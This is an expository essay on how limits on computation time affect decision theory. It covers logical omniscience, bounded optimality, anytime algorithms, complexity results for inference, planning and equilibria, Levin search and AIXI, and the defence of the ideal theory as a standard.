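# Deciding within a limited number of computation steps: what it means for decision theory

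## What it means to decide within a limited number of steps

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) ought to choose when it cannot be sure what its options will lead to. In the standard version, the agent gives each possible outcome a probability and a value, combines the two into one number per option, and takes the option with the highest number. In practice this calculation takes time, but in the standard version the agent has its answer as soon as it has its beliefs and values.

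Real agents decide by running a procedure whose elementary operations each take time, and they often have to act before it finishes. A step limit caps the number of elementary operations the procedure can carry out before the agent has to use its output. Philosophers, economists, game theorists and computer scientists have asked how such a limit affects decision theory, often using the term "bounded rationality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced that term in 1957. Two years earlier, he had called on economists to describe rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have.

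### Expected utility and logical omniscience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the standard theory with a walk and an umbrella. The walker has two acts open to her, taking the umbrella or leaving it. There are two states of the world that she does not control, rain and no rain. Each combination of act and state has an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much she prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is then

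EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if she does A, U(o) is the utility of o, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Say that rain has probability 0.6. Being dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella comes to 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Ideal decision theory is the claim that a rational agent always takes the option of highest expected utility, with no charge or delay for working out which option that is.

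Standard decision theory ignores the computation needed to reach a decision. This matters little when the work is one line of arithmetic, but in harder cases it amounts to a large assumption called logical omniscience, which is that the agent is certain of every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. The usual axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent who obeys them can be unsure whether it will rain but never whether a theorem is true, however long the proof. The rule of choosing the option with the highest expected utility also relies on this assumption, because which option has the largest sum is a mathematical fact, and the ideal agent knows it without adding anything up.

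An example from Elga and Rayo (2021), *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, shows how odd the standard theory's results can be. Professor Moriarty has set Dr Watson a logic problem and will explode a bomb unless Watson gives the right answer by noon. Experienced logicians need hours for the problem, and Watson has seconds. Then he learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Obviously he may look at it, but the standard theory implies that looking is a mistake. On that theory Watson is already certain of the answer, because it is a logical truth, so looking takes a little effort and gains him nothing.

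*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a simpler example, with no adversary. An agent chooses between two options. One pays the 10^100-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain. The ideal theory's only instruction is to compute the digit, then take the first option if it is 1 and the second if it is 0. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, had worried about bets on remote digits of π in the 1960s.

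No agent using known methods can follow that instruction. The number of steps these methods need to reach the n-th digit grows at least in proportion to n, and a machine that had carried out 10^18 operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. Most people would take the 0.6 because they would treat the digit as a coin toss, which makes the first option worth only 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues share that intuition, provided that no computation within the agent's limits predicts such digits better than chance. To their knowledge, whether such a computation exists is an open question. But the ideal theory cannot supply the reasoning behind the intuition. The digit follows from the definition of π, so any claim about it has probability 0 or 1, and the first option is worth either 0 or 1, never 0.5.

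### An agent that thinks while the world moves

A decision theory with a step limit needs to describe an agent that computes while the world keeps changing. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, gives a simple description of such an agent. Time is divided into ticks, and in each tick the machine receives an observation, runs its program for a finite number of instructions, updates its internal state and outputs an action. Often the program has not reached a decision by the end of the tick, so the machine outputs either a null action (it does nothing) or a repeat of its previous action. The world then moves to its next state, which depends on a null action just as it would on any other.

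While an agent is still thinking, it is in effect taking a default action. A driver who is still deciding whether to take an exit when she reaches it will drive past it. How bad this is depends on the default, since doing nothing is harmless for someone choosing a holiday but very dangerous for someone steering a ship.

If a machine runs k instructions per tick and an answer is due after t ticks, the step limit is k × t. The limit is higher if the machine is faster or there is more time before the deadline, so an agent's step limit depends partly on the situation it is in.

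Russell and Subramanian next distinguish two meanings of "agent": the agent function and the agent program. An agent function pairs every possible history of observations with an action. It is purely abstract, and nothing in it takes time. An agent program is code that runs on a particular machine. Every program, run on a given machine, produces an agent function, which includes the null actions that occur while the program is still computing. A program that computes for nine ticks and moves on the tenth therefore implements a different function from one that makes the same move at once, because its function includes nine null actions. Many agent functions can't be implemented by any program on a given machine.

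A problem is computable if some program eventually returns the answer, however long it takes. It is feasible for a given machine if some program on that machine returns the answer by the time the agent needs it. Far fewer agent functions are feasible than computable. Every digit of π is computable, for example, but a single bet on a distant digit also counts as feasible, because "take the first option" and "take the second option" are both short programs and one of them is right, even though nobody can tell which. The distinction becomes useful when one program has to handle many such bets, each on a different digit.

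Russell and Subramanian use the example of a personal computer playing tournament chess against human grandmasters. The ideal agent function for this environment picks the moves that maximise the expected number of points. It is easy to write a program that searches every possible continuation to the end of the game and returns the best move in any position. But that program does not implement the ideal function, because its clock runs out while it is still searching and it loses on time. Finding the best move may take 10^50 times longer than the clock allows.

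Russell and Subramanian call a program calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it began deliberating. They think artificial intelligence research had in practice been studying this property. Calculative rationality shows that a program could do the right thing "in principle", but it can be almost useless to an agent that has to act. The section *Computational Limits* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that there may be little use in spending ten minutes to find out what was the best thing to do ten minutes ago.

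### Three ways in which time can matter

How much a late answer loses depends on the situation, and Russell and Subramanian define three cases.

With a fixed deadline, an action has the same value whenever it is taken up to a known time, and makes no difference after that. Russell and Subramanian treat the deadline as mainly part of the utility function rather than the environment, because the value of acting changes at that moment. They compare it to a starter's pistol, which constrains action before the signal rather than after it.

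With a constant cost of time, each tick of delay reduces utility by the same amount, c. If the agent takes the same action at time t₂ instead of an earlier time t₁, utility falls by c(t₂ − t₁). Consulting a lawyer and keeping a taxi waiting are examples. A constant cost is a useful approximation over short periods, but it cannot hold indefinitely because utilities have a finite range.

In the last case, the agent doesn't know when time will run out and has only a probability distribution over the deadline. Russell and Subramanian consider this more common than either of the other cases. For example, an automated mail sorter has to read the address on each piece and send it to a bin before the next piece arrives, or the machine jams, and the pieces arrive at random intervals. If the agent gets a signal at the deadline, it can keep computing until then and hand over its best answer, but without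 a signal it has to choose when to stop. Researchers face a similar choice when they can publish a paper as it stands or improve it further and risk that someone else publishes first.

The same question can call for different behaviour in each case. Suppose the π bet concerns a much nearer digit, one that a given machine can compute in an hour. The agent loses nothing by computing it if the deadline is two hours away, but there is no point in starting if only thirty minutes remain. If each minute of computing reduces the agent's payoff, the answer has to be worth at least the total reduction over sixty minutes. If the deadline could fall at any moment, the agent may not get the full hour, and how much it risks by computing depends on what it receives if time runs out before it has chosen.

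### Procedures that cope with a time limit

Computer scientists traditionally ask how long an algorithm takes to finish. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, which dates from 1987, Horvitz (2013) argued that an agent under pressure instead needs to know how good an answer it can get in the time available. His examples came from medicine, where the harm from delay varies with the urgency of the case and the physician is often unsure how great it is. Under such pressure, an approximation can have a higher expected value than the exact method, even when it is known to be suboptimal.

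In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) worked out what a suitable algorithm would look like. They imagined a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and somebody behind it puts objects on at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object and react to it before the object reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time it has varies from one object to the next, and it may have to divide its processor's time among several objects.

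A procedure that needs a fixed amount of time and returns nothing until it finishes does well here only if the time available hardly varies. If it varies a lot, the robot will often be left with the null reaction, and at other times will have minutes it can't use. Dean and Boddy wanted procedures that one can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that return some answer whenever one stops them, and whose answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. They named these anytime algorithms. One example is a program that searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and always keeps the best move found so far.

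An agent that can stop computing at any time still has to decide when to stop. In the textbook's illustration, an anytime algorithm keeps finding better actions, but each unit of time spent waiting subtracts a constant amount from the value of acting. The net value is highest after about 2.5 units. An agent that computes for more than 4.3 units does worse than if it had acted on its first guess, which took virtually no computation.

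The other kind of procedure is the contract algorithm, which needs to know its total run time when it starts. With ten seconds agreed in advance, it can pick a depth of search that fills ten seconds; stop it after six and it may have nothing to show. This suits a fixed deadline and is risky under an unknown one. There is a remedy, though. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, describe how to build an interruptible procedure out of a contract algorithm by running it again and again. (They count contract algorithms as anytime algorithms too, but Dean and Boddy's definition fits only the interruptible kind.)

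If the runs last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the agent can be interrupted at any point after the first run and use the answer from the longest run it has completed. This wastes some work. If the interruption comes just before 15 seconds have passed, the longest completed run is the 4-second one, so the agent has used nearly four times as long as its answer needed. Zilberstein et al., in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, show how to order the runs optimally, whether or not the agent has a probability distribution for the deadline.

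Neither kind of algorithm helps the agent in the π bet because, unless there is an undiscovered shortcut, doing part of the computation is no more useful than doing none of it. In many practical problems, partial computation does help. For example, a half-finished search for a good route usually finds a passable one.

### Time, memory and information

A lack of time is easily confused with a lack of information. The walker with the umbrella lacks information. Looking at the sky would help her, but another hour of arithmetic would not. In the π bet, there is nothing left to observe, because the definition of π already settles the digit, and the bettor lacks only the time to compute it. The ideal theory handles the walker's case well. It takes expectations over the agent's own beliefs, so, as Russell and Subramanian point out, it does not require the agent to know everything about the world.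 Simon's programme covered both shortages, but the ideal theory cannot represent a shortage of computation. Watson's note does not fit neatly into either category, because reading it is an observation, but it gives him the result of a computation he had no time to do.

Memory is a separate limit. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory cannot store the best reply to every chess position, however long it runs. Game theorists have often limited memory by modelling players as automata with a fixed number of internal states. The textbook also includes numerical accuracy as a limit, since computers do not represent real numbers exactly. In practice the limits trade off against one another (a program with a large table of stored results has less to compute), but an argument about one limit does not automatically apply to the others.

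### Five views of what follows

People who accept all of this still disagree about what it does to decision theory, partly because they want different things from a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a normative standard, against which one evaluates decisions, from prescriptive advice on how a particular agent should go about making them. Its example is arithmetic. Peano's axioms are the standard for a child's sums as much as for an adult's, and they are no guide to teaching either of them. Whether decision theory can be split in the same way is one of the things in dispute. There are five main views:

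- Ideal decision theory remains the standard of rational choice, and agents with limited computing power should try to approximate it.
- Thinking is an act like any other, so an agent should weigh what a further computation would cost against how much it would improve the final choice.
- The thing to judge is the program rather than the single choice, and the best an agent can do is to run the best program that its machine can run, a property known as bounded optimality.
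- Agents should stop trying to optimise and use rules that are good enough, such as Simon's satisficing, where one searches until an option reaches a preset level and then takes it.
- Logical omniscience is itself the error, and a better theory of rational belief would allow an agent who has not computed the digit of π to give it a probability of one half and take the 0.6.

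## Which decisions cannot be computed in time

Someone who faces 60 yes-or-no choices in a row has 2^60 possible plans, about 1.15 × 10^18. A machine that checks a billion plans a second needs about 36 years to check them all. A machine a thousand times faster needs only about thirteen days, but in 36 years it can check every plan for only about 70 choices, because each further choice doubles the number of plans and ten doublings multiply it by roughly a thousand.

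The number of plans grows much faster when a plan depends on what the agent observes along the way. Suppose the agent has two actions at every step, and each action leads to one of two observations. A complete plan needs an instruction for every sequence of observations the agent might have seen before each step. There is one instruction for the first step, two for the second, four for the third, and 31 in all for five steps. Each instruction can name either action, so there are 2^31 plans, about two billion. The machine that checks a billion plans a second would get through them in about two seconds. It would need 292 years for the 2^63 plans with six steps, and about 5 × 10^21 years for the 2^127 plans with seven.

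A decision with a huge number of possible plans is not necessarily hard, though, because the agent may not have to look at them all. It can work backwards, finding the best last action for each situation it might be in, then the best action before that, and so on. The work then grows with the number of possible histories instead of the number of plans. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives the number of histories as (actions × observations)^steps, which is 4^5 = 1,024 in the five-step case. That is far fewer than the number of plans, but at 30 steps the number of histories is back up to 2^60.

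Other problems have better shortcuts. There may be more routes between two cities than anyone could list, but navigation software finds the shortest one almost instantly by building it up from the shortest routes to places in between. Whether a problem can be solved within a step limit therefore depends on whether a shortcut exists. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps problems require, provides answers for several of the calculations that ideal decision theory assumes an agent can do.

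### Undecidable, intractable and merely slow

In complexity theory, a "problem" is a family of questions of the same form, such as finding the shortest route on any map. Each map is an instance, and an instance's size, n, is the length of its description.

A problem is undecidable if no program gives the right answer to every instance, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Some planning problems are undecidable too. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites proofs of this for cases where an agent sees only part of the state of the world and its plans have no last step.

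A problem is intractable if programs can solve it, but only in a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n. Other problems are slow only because the instance is very large, and their number of steps grows as, say, n² or n³. For example, the standard method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ operations. When n is one million, that takes 63 years at a billion operations a second, which is longer than the 60 choices take. But in the same time, a machine a thousand times faster could multiply tables with ten times as many rows and columns, while it could handle only ten more choices.

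Slow, intractable and undecidable problems can all leave an agent without an answer at its deadline, but they call for different responses. Faster hardware helps with a slow problem. It does little for an intractable one, so the agent has to look for easier special cases or settle for approximations. For an undecidable problem, no method works in every case, however much time the agent has.

In the π bet, the work required by known methods grows in proportion to the position of the digit. Writing out a position such as 10^100 takes only 101 digits, and each digit added to the position multiplies the work by ten. Known methods therefore take exponential time relative to the length of the question. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

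### P, NP and PSPACE

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, that is, in fewer steps than a fixed power of the input length n. Computer scientists usually treat P as the class of tractable problems, but this convention is rough, since a program that needs n^50 steps is useless in practice.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is the travelling salesman problem of deciding whether there is a tour of a given list of cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding such a tour, but anyone given a tour can check its length by adding up the legs. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

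A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one shows how to translate each instance of a known NP-hard problem, in polynomial time, into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. An NP-hard problem that is in NP is called NP-complete.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It contains all of NP, because a program can try the possible proofs one after another and reuse the same memory for each. Typical PSPACE problems alternate between choices and events. An example is deciding whether an agent has a first action that, whatever happens next, leaves it a second action that leads to success whatever happens after that. The hardest problems in the class are called PSPACE-complete. Most computer scientists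 believe that PSPACE is larger than P, but this too is unproven.

### Working out the probabilities

An agent that maximises expected utility needs the probability of each outcome given what it has observed. With 50 yes-or-no variables, a table of the probability of every combination would have about 10^15 entries. A Bayesian network replaces this table with a diagram in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, and a small table of probabilities for each variable. If no variable depends directly on more than three others, 400 numbers are enough for all 50.

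The agent still has to compute the probability it wants from those 400 numbers. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that this calculation is NP-hard. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that the result applies to methods that must handle any network and any set of observations, and that their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

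Computing probabilities in a Bayesian network is hard because it can require solving a logic puzzle that is NP-complete. The puzzle lists conditions on, say, 100 yes-or-no variables and asks whether any assignment of values meets them all. It can be turned into a network in which each variable is a fair coin toss and a final variable is true exactly when the tosses meet every condition. The probability that the final variable is true is above zero if the puzzle has a solution and zero otherwise. A program that could always compute this probability quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

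Approximating probabilities is NP-hard too, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) states that the result holds for approximation "in any sense", even when the agent has observed only one variable. This matters because an agent may not need exact probabilities. If the puzzle has a single solution, for example, the probability in question is 2^-100, and rounding it to zero would make no difference to most decisions.

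In the same puzzle, suppose the agent has learned that the final variable is true, and asks how probable it is that the first toss came up "yes". A very crude estimate, with an error of less than one half, is enough to choose a value for that toss. If the estimate is one half or more, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has "yes" in first place. If the estimate is lower, some solution has "no" there. The agent can write that value into the puzzle and ask about the second toss. After 100 such estimates it has a full solution, if there is one, and can easily check it.

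This argument depends on a network with extreme probabilities, since the final variable is certain to be true or certain to be false once the tosses are known. Dagum and Luby's hardness result also concerns networks that allow probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. According to Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, Dagum and Luby also showed in 1997 that efficient approximation is possible when every probability stays a fixed distance away from 0, which helps an agent whose instruments all fail occasionally.

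However, it does not carry over to every kind of inference. Abdelbar and colleagues proved that finding the most probable explanation of the observations, even approximately, remains NP-hard under this restriction. So a physician's program might be able to estimate how likely one disease is but not find the most likely complete explanation of the patient's symptoms.

### Planning ahead

The usual model for a sequence of decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent sees which state the world is in, takes an action and receives a reward. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) note that finding the best plan for such a process takes polynomial time. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the method is the backward calculation described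 above. It is efficient in this model because the agent needs only one instruction per state and step, however it reached that state.

They also proved that these problems are P-complete, meaning among the hardest in P, and concluded that highly parallel algorithms most likely cannot solve them. Adding processors is a common way for an agent to fit more operations in before a deadline, but it helps little if each stage of a calculation has to wait for the one before.

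Sometimes the agent cannot see the state and has to infer it, as a physician infers a disease from test results. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in this case is PSPACE-complete, so it is even less likely to have a polynomial-time method than the NP-complete problems. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that deciding whether some plan exceeds a given expected value is PSPACE-complete even when the actions only gather information and do not change the hidden state, as when a physician orders tests but gives no treatment.

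Even a nearly optimal plan can be too hard to compute in time. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for some variations of planning with a hidden state, a polynomial-time method that always came within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best plan would imply that P = NP or P = PSPACE. The designer of an agent that faces such a problem therefore has to choose between this guarantee and efficient computation.

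An agent could also consider only plans with a short description. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, this lowers the complexity of finding the best plan from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete. But the agent would still have to calculate the expected reward of a given short plan, which is itself PP-complete (PP is a class that lies between NP and PSPACE). So there may not be enough time to calculate exactly how good one plan is, let alone compare it with the others. An agent can often get a usable estimate by simulating the plan many times, but ideal decision theory does not cover estimates.

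### Choosing among other choosers

When the outcome depends on other agents' choices, the probabilities depend on what those agents will do. Game theory's standard answer is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and moves has one if players may randomise. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou point out in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that his proof is non-constructive. It establishes that an equilibrium exists without giving an efficient way to find it.

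NP-hardness is the wrong measure of this difficulty because the natural yes-or-no question is whether the game has an equilibrium, and the answer is always yes. Papadimitriou had therefore introduced a class called PPAD for problems where a certain kind of argument guarantees a solution. The argument concerns a finite network of one-way roads in which each point has at most one road in and one road out. If a path through the network has a start, it must also have an end. But a short program may describe a network with 2^100 points, and following the path one point at a time could take longer than the age of the universe.

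Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2005 that finding an equilibrium in a game with four or more players is PPAD-complete, so a fast method would solve every problem of this kind. The result later came down to three players and then, through work by Chen and Deng that *PPAD (complexity)* records, to two. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PPAD-complete problem. Daskalakis and colleagues read their result as evidence about economic life as well: in some games it would take prohibitively long for the players to converge on an equilibrium. If that is right, equilibrium is a doubtful prediction of what even very capable players will do in those games. (Limits on computation can also change which outcomes the players are able to sustain, a separate matter.)

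### Worst cases and unproved assumptions

These results have two limitations. First, most of them describe the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P differs from NP, no polynomial-time program solves every instance, but a program may still do well on almost every instance an agent will meet. Second, many of the results rest on conjectures. If P equals NP, Cooper's proof would not show that exact inference in Bayesian networks is intractable, though it might still be slow.

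The worst-case objection is strong, and much research has gone into finding the easy cases. In Bayesian networks, for example, inference is fast when there is never more than one path between two variables. In *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, Suermondt and Cooper discuss a way to use the same fast algorithm in other networks. The method fixes the values of a set of variables, called the loop cutset, to break every loop, and runs the algorithm once for each combination of those values. If ten yes-or-no variables are enough, that takes 1,024 runs, which is manageable even in a network of thousands of variables. If 60 are needed, it takes 2^60 runs.

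This is the idea behind parameterised complexity, which measures an instance by its size and by a second number that describes its structure, here the size of the cutset. The time may grow exponentially with the second number but only modestly with the first. An agent can then solve large problems exactly if the structure of its world keeps the second number small. It may still have to find that structure, and Suermondt and Cooper proved that choosing the best loop cutset is itself NP-hard. This matters less in practice because they also give a polynomial-time method that finds a small cutset, though not always the best one.

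Ideal decision theory applies to every situation, so the hardness results count against the claim that one could build an agent that always follows it. They do not show that a given agent will fail at a given decision. They describe how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and small problems can be manageable even when that growth is exponential. For example, 20 yes-or-no choices give only about a million plans. But hard cases are not always rare. Common encryption methods depend on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of large numbers, which seems to be hard for ordinary, randomly chosen keys.

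Some limits do not depend on unproven conjectures. *On the computational complexity of algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) laid the foundations for the time hierarchy theorem. According to this theorem, a machine given sufficiently more time can solve problems that it could not solve before. For example, some problems with inputs of length n can be solved in about n² steps but not in about n.

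The proof constructs a yes-or-no problem that no program can solve within T steps, where T may depend on the size of the input. The correct answers are defined by a program D, which receives the code of another yes-or-no program p, runs p on p's own code for up to T steps, and returns the opposite of p's answer, or "no" if p has not finished by then. Any program that always finishes within T steps disagrees with D when the input is its own code, so it does not solve the problem. D itself does finish, but it needs somewhat more than T steps because it has to simulate p and count the steps.

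P is therefore smaller than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Some of the results in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* state that, for certain variations of the planning problem, no efficient method has such a guarantee unless P = EXP. Since P is not equal to EXP, no efficient method has such a guarantee for those variations, and this conclusion does not depend on a conjecture. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* likewise describes the best plan as "provably not computable" in polynomial time when the state is hidden or the description of the system is very compact.

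The hierarchy theorem means that there is no general point at which thinking longer stops producing new answers. However, its proof relies on an artificial problem, and an agent might never face one like it. The theorem also doesn't show whether the new answers are worth waiting for.

### Sharing time among all programs

So far the agent has needed a program suited to its problem. Suppose it doesn't have one. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method that runs every program, so the agent doesn't need to know which one is right. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes how it works.

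The method applies to problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres. A program of length l bits gets a share 2^-l of the available time, so each extra bit halves its share. If no program's code is the beginning of another's, the shares add up to at most 1. The method checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one. In practice, the method can run in phases. In phase i, every program shorter than i bits runs for 2^(i − l) steps, so the total time roughly doubles from one phase to the next.

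If a program of length l finds and checks a solution in s steps, Levin search needs at most about 2^l × s steps. If the program is 20 bits long and runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10^9 steps, or one second on a machine that carries out a billion a second. For a 40-bit program with the same running time, the search takes nearly thirteen days, and for a 60-bit program, which is shorter than eight characters of ordinary text, it takes about 36,000 years.

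Levin search is remarkable in theory because the factor 2^l stays the same as the instances get larger. Up to that constant, it is as fast as the best program for the problem, including programs nobody has thought of. Hutter warns against taking much comfort from this, because computer scientists routinely ignore constants when they compare algorithms, so a factor of 10^42 counts the same as a factor of 1. But he also mentions that researchers have carefully applied Levin search to some difficult machine learning problems.

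Many decisions do not meet the condition that solutions are quick to check. It is easy to confirm that a tour is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, but much harder to confirm that no other tour is shorter still. Hutter's own algorithm replaces the check with a mathematical proof. It starts from a precise specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and divides its time among three tasks:

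- 10% goes to listing all possible proofs and picking out those which establish that some program solves the problem within some time bound.
- 10% goes to calculating those time bounds for the instance at hand.
- 80% goes to running whichever program currently has the lowest bound.

For any program with a proof of this kind, the total time is at most five times the program's proven bound, plus the time to calculate the bound, plus a constant. The constant comes from the search for the proof and is at least 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits. For a 1,000-bit proof (about 125 characters), the constant exceeds 10^300 steps, far more than the machine in the π bet could have completed since the Big Bang. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and says they seem to rule out a direct implementation.

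### AIXI and its time-limited version

Hutter also applied this approach to agents. His model AIXI, introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), is ideal decision theory for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. The agent considers every program that could be generating its observations and weights each by 2^-l, where l is the program's length, so that simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all these programs.

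No program can compute AIXI's choices. Leike and Hutter proved that, for AIXI as Hutter originally defined it, no program can even approximate them with a sequence of outputs that eventually settles on the right action. This corrected Hutter's earlier claim in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. One obstacle is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Either will then do, but a program that calculates both values ever more precisely cannot determine whether they are equal or differ by a tiny amount. The other obstacle is how the original definition handles an endless future.

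Both obstacles disappear if one changes the definition of value slightly and accepts any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. A program can then approximate the agent's choices, in that its answers are eventually good enough. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm. But it provides no way to tell how good the current answer is or how much longer to wait, and this information made Dean and Boddy's anytime algorithms useful on the conveyor belt.

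AIXItl is the computable version of AIXI. It limits each program to t computation steps per action and l bits in length. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the construction. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain. To keep a program from winning with an inflated estimate, the set-up stage searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate. To choose each action, AIXItl runs every remaining program for t steps and takes the action with the highest estimate.

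The resulting agent, AIXItl, does at least as well, measured by these estimates, as any program within the two limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its own reward. The guarantee doesn't cover any good programs that lack such a proof or can't justify high estimates in time. AIXItl may also switch programs at every step, and one program may be bad at continuing what another began, a problem Hutter compares to taking over someone else's game of chess.

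AIXItl needs on the order of t × 2^l steps per action, after a set-up stage that typically takes far longer. If t is 1,000 and l is only 100, each action requires about 10^33 steps, or 4 × 10^16 years at a billion steps a second. A finite number of steps is enough for many purposes in mathematics, but it is of little use to an agent in a changing world. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, a machine running AIXItl would output null actions for 4 × 10^16 years before its first real move, which would respond to an observation from long ago.

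AIXItl competes with programs that use t steps per action, but it uses 2^l times as many, so a machine limited to t steps per action cannot run it. An agent that stayed within t steps and did at least as well as every other program within that limit would be more desirable, but Hutter thought it might not exist.

Hutter acknowledges how much computation this takes, but argues that reducing the design of intelligent agents to "(mere) computational questions" is progress. That is reasonable if the aim is to define what an ideal agent would do, but his own examples show that the remaining computation can be impractical. Reading an encrypted message is easy for AIXI once it has the public key, because it only has to learn a short rule and the model leaves out the computation needed to apply it. AIXItl could also read the message in theory, but it would need an impractical amount of set-up time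 to find the prime factors of the key.

### Functions with no fastest program

The speed of Levin search and Hutter's algorithm is measured against that of the fastest program for a problem. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no fastest program. His speed-up theorem shows how to construct a function such that, for every program that computes it, another computes it far faster on all but finitely many inputs. The speed-up can be large enough to cut a million steps to a thousand, and 10^12 steps to a million. The same is true of the faster program, so there is always a still faster one.

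For such a function, it is meaningless to advise using the fastest method or to state how many steps the function "really" requires. Hutter's algorithm avoids this problem because it considers only programs with a proof of correctness and a proven time bound. Hutter points out that the ever faster programs also get longer, and that no procedure can generate the whole sequence of them.

The theorem probably doesn't matter much for practical decisions. The functions it concerns are artificial, and the finitely many exceptions could include every input an agent ever meets. A real machine also has limited memory, so it can hold only finitely many programs. For a given set of instances and a given step limit, at least one of those programs does as well as any other, even if nobody has a practical way to tell which.

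## First view: the ideal theory remains the standard and limited agents approximate it

People who hold the first view use ideal decision theory as a standard for judging choices. They don't expect anyone to choose by applying it, so they don't think the theory is wrong about rational choice just because no agent can carry it out in every case.

A chess player who has lost a game may review it with a strong computer program and find that her 23rd move threw away a win. She had two minutes left and could not have found the winning move. Her way of choosing may have been as good as anyone could manage in that time, but the move was still a mistake, and it helps her to know that.

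Moral philosophers make the same distinction. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and critics object that nobody has time to add up the consequences of everything they do. A common reply is that the principle is a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and not a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Someone who keeps promises out of habit may do more good than someone who calculates each time.

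An approximation also needs something to approximate. Suppose a driver has to visit 100 addresses and return home. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest tour, but there is a fast method that never returns one more than twice as long. It starts by finding the shortest set of roads that connects all the addresses. This set is no longer than the shortest tour, because the tour also connects them. Driving along each road in the set twice visits every address and ends at home, and skipping addresses already visited doesn't lengthen the trip. The driver then has a guarantee about how her tour compares with the best one, although nobody has found the best one. (For some planning problems with a hidden state, as the nonapproximability results showed, an efficient method with this kind of guarantee is unlikely or impossible.)

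### What Savage wanted the theory for

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, derived expected utility theory from seven postulates about preference. He thought one could read them as a crude prediction of how people behave, but he mainly used them to "police my own decisions for consistency". If he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h, and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as when someone pointed out a contradiction in his beliefs. When he looked at the three preferences side by side, he found it easy to reverse one.

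Savage did not think anyone could apply the theory to everything at once. Taken to its extreme, it would require a person to choose a single policy for the rest of her life, with an instruction for every contingency. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought people could not even plan a picnic that way. He proposed applying the theory to "small worlds", simplified problems that leave out most of what might matter. He could give no general rule for choosing them and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

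Defenders often add that idealisation is normal in science. Physicists, for example, calculate with frictionless surfaces although real surfaces have friction. Savage was more cautious about this comparison. He agreed that geometry and the theory of perfect competition are useful although inexact, but those theories describe the world, whereas his own is a code of consistency for the person who applies it. A physicist can check how much ignoring friction matters by comparing a prediction with a measurement. A norm cannot be checked this way, so a defender has to explain what it means to be close to the ideal and why being close is good.

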